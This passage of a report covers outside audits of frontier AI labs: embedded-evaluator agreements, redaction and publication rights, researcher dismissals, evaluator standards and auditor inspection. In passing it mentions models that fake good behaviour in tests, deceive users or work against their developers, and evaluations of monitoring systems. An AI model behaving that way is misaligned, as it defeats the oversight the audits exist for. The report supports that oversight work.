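Strict rules on independence also shrink the supply of auditors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the AI companies during their careers. A regulator that excluded everyone with a past or personal connection might have very few experts left. Requiring auditors to disclose their connections, and keeping them off assessments in which they have a direct stake, seems more practical than a complete ban.

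Money doesn't quickly produce more experts. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

A competent auditor must also keep secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But a company deciding whether to show an auditor its unreleased models would want to know about both incidents, and they help explain why companies insist that auditors use company devices and offices.

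Frontier AI auditors are not licensed yet, and California's qualification rules and registry are still some way off. For now, AI companies decide what to require of their auditors. Anthropic lists four conditions for its outside evaluators: expertise, including the ability to notice when a model fakes good behaviour in a test; financial and operational independence; sufficient access; and freedom to publish.

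### The embedded agreements of autumn 2026

Amodei pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them similar access. The agreements that followed differ considerably. The table compares Anthropic's October terms for METR, as reported by Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and NDTV, with OpenAI's November terms, as quoted by thezvi. Entries marked "Apollo" come from Apollo's agreement and may not apply to the other three assessors.

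| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A defined task for each assessor |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems, depending on the task |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Internal Slack messages and material outside the agreed scope |
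| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else (Apollo) |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable (Apollo) |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | The assessor may explain how they affect its conclusions (Apollo) |
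| Veto | None | No approval of the full text |
| Delay | Not among the reported terms | OpenAI may request one |

The largest difference is in the subject. METR can follow a problem at Anthropic from one team to another, while each of OpenAI's assessors has a particular job:

- Apollo will spend four months testing its four claims about whether models work against their developers, and will publish two reports.
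- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It chooses its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI uses late in training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect release decisions.
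- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing, because its main readers are the people whose work it examines. METR's role is independent but narrow, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the central question in a compliance audit.

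These are short pilots, and thezvi also calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. According to ITPro, OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord that AI executives signed in September. The accord requires much less than Altman had promised, so OpenAI could meet its terms without keeping his promise.

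Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous, but METR is the only evaluator that has them. SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs the company's approval to publish. This falls short of Anthropic's own condition that evaluators be free to publish. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage and that it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the current review.

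Even at the top tier, METR's team works apart from the rest of the organisation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents most of the colleagues best able to spot mistakes from checking the work. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it aims to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

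Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for a government agency and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

### Who controls the report

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in some of the talks, and a week later it announced that METR's reports would not be subject to any veto.

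Anthropic says that this account does not describe all of its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI says that it does not ask to approve whole reports and that evaluators can disclose major redactions.

The companies' main worry is that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor. One proposed safeguard is to have employees watch the evaluators work, but this could discourage staff from speaking openly. Another is to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to find enough evaluators in a field with so few experts.

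Redaction is a harder problem, because a trade secret may also be evidence of risk. Details of how a company trained a model, for instance, could help a competitor but also show why the model learned to deceive its users. If redaction removes the evidence for a report's conclusion, readers have little besides the auditor's reputation to judge it by.

Evaluators can reduce the harm from redactions by describing what is missing. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. METR stated that its four-company report, published later that spring, contained no redactions of information important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still can't see the missing material, but they know that someone outside the company has seen it and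 whether it mattered.

METR and Redwood Research had weaker rights when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Both evaluators said they expected more openness in future work. Apollo's terms in November allowed it to explain the effect of redactions.

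Evaluators who have the right to publish may still censor themselves. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was meant to take two days at OpenAI but grew to six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that fear of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced some of their decisions. That fear is reasonable as long as outsiders need a company's invitation to investigate, but it means readers can't assume that the report's mildest passages reflect only the evidence.

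### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors need employees to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safe that is for the employees. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety and alignment researchers. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied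 that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal that its own investigation had confirmed the violations and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators.

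Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and the three dispute its account. Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to cut ties with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The chilling effect Wang described is harder to rule out, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

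Clear written rules would help both sides. A company could list in advance what staff may tell an embedded assessor, and Anthropic's short list of forbidden categories comes close to that. OpenAI's list of approved people protects those it includes, but it may leave out an employee with bad news. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees who speak to assessors would need the same protection.

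### Standards that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has produced the most practical standard so far, AEF-1. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" and has evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

In its answers to those questions, SecureBio disclosed how little time it had to assess OpenAI's Astra model. The standard helped make the shortage public but gave SecureBio no power to demand more time. Readers can still use such a disclosure to decide how much weight to give the result, which most company reports don't allow them to do.

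The September letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, concerns the companies' side of the relationship. Besides the limits on ownership and commercial ties, the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and protection from retaliation, and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to admit several groups of evaluators, with the same access as its own safety staff. A company would then find it harder to silence criticism by dropping one group, and the groups could check each other's results.

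The letter's terms allow a company to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic could therefore pay Faculty and still satisfy that clause. But an evaluator on a fixed fee can worry about whether its contract will be renewed. Neither AEF-1 nor the letter binds a company that ignores it.

In CDT guidelines for policymakers, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take the public's perspective and argue that an audit should examine the incentives inside an AI company as well as its technology. For example, an auditor may learn more about the next release by finding out that managers earn a bonus for releasing a model on time than by running another round of practice break-ins.

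Koivula and Tlaie would go further and have recognised bodies accredit assessors, once there are standards for methods and for how much evidence is enough. The standards need to come first because, although an accreditation body can easily check whether an auditor owns shares in a client, it can't sensibly check whether the auditor's tests are good enough until experts agree on what that means. Experts don't agree on this for dangerous capabilities.

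### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation shows that an auditor was fit to begin work, but an accredited auditor can still do a careless job. The US Congress addressed this problem in financial auditing by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can punish them. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

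Inspection of AI auditors is still only a proposal. Inspectors would choose some finished audits, read the auditor's notes, repeat some of the tests and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They could have an effect without checking every audit. If an auditor produces 20 reports a year and two are unsound, an inspector who examines five at random has a 45% chance of choosing at least one unsound report. If the auditor doesn't improve, the chance over three years of such inspections is 83%.

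The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises an unsound report on sight. In finance, inspectors can compare an audit with detailed rules and with invoices and bank records. An inspector of AI audits may find that the auditor tested a model version that no longer exists, or used a method that experts dispute. The board would also have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the auditors and the AI companies, and protect the secrets of all these organisations in one place.

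As a cheaper first step, Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality. This would need no new agency, but it would depend on publication rights that many evaluators still lack. The field is also so small that a reviewer may be a friend or competitor of the person under review.

### Weak audits, and the case for light arrangements

A bad audit can be worse than none if it protects the company from criticism it deserves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, whose audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

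Weak audits become more dangerous as the rewards for being audited grow. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer large discounts to companies that undergo credible assessments, and in California a recognised audit may count in a company's favour in court. These incentives are sensible if the audit is good, but a weak audit gives the company cheaper insurance and a better legal defence without making it any safer, and customers may take fewer precautions of their own.

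There is an argument for strict rules, but there is also a reasonable case for keeping them light for now. Embedded evaluation began only in 2026, and a law passed today might set the wrong terms. Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders in within weeks of promising to, which is probably faster than a legislature would have acted. Companies may also invite fewer evaluators if they must always give them an unlimited right to publish. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. Strict accreditation rules could have that result by keeping newcomers out.

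Voluntary terms are a problem because the company can narrow them. Trump has called the White House accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how independent reviews should work. Korbak described Altman's promise of employee-like access as "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

How much this matters depends on what the work is for. If Goodfire finds a fault in a training run and OpenAI fixes it, the model is better even if the public never reads about it, so light terms do little harm. But an insurer or regulator who relies on an auditor's conclusion needs to know that the company couldn't choose a lenient auditor, remove evidence or end the work when it became uncomfortable. Private agreements have begun to limit the removal of evidence, but they still let the company choose its auditor and, in most cases, decide whether to invite it back.
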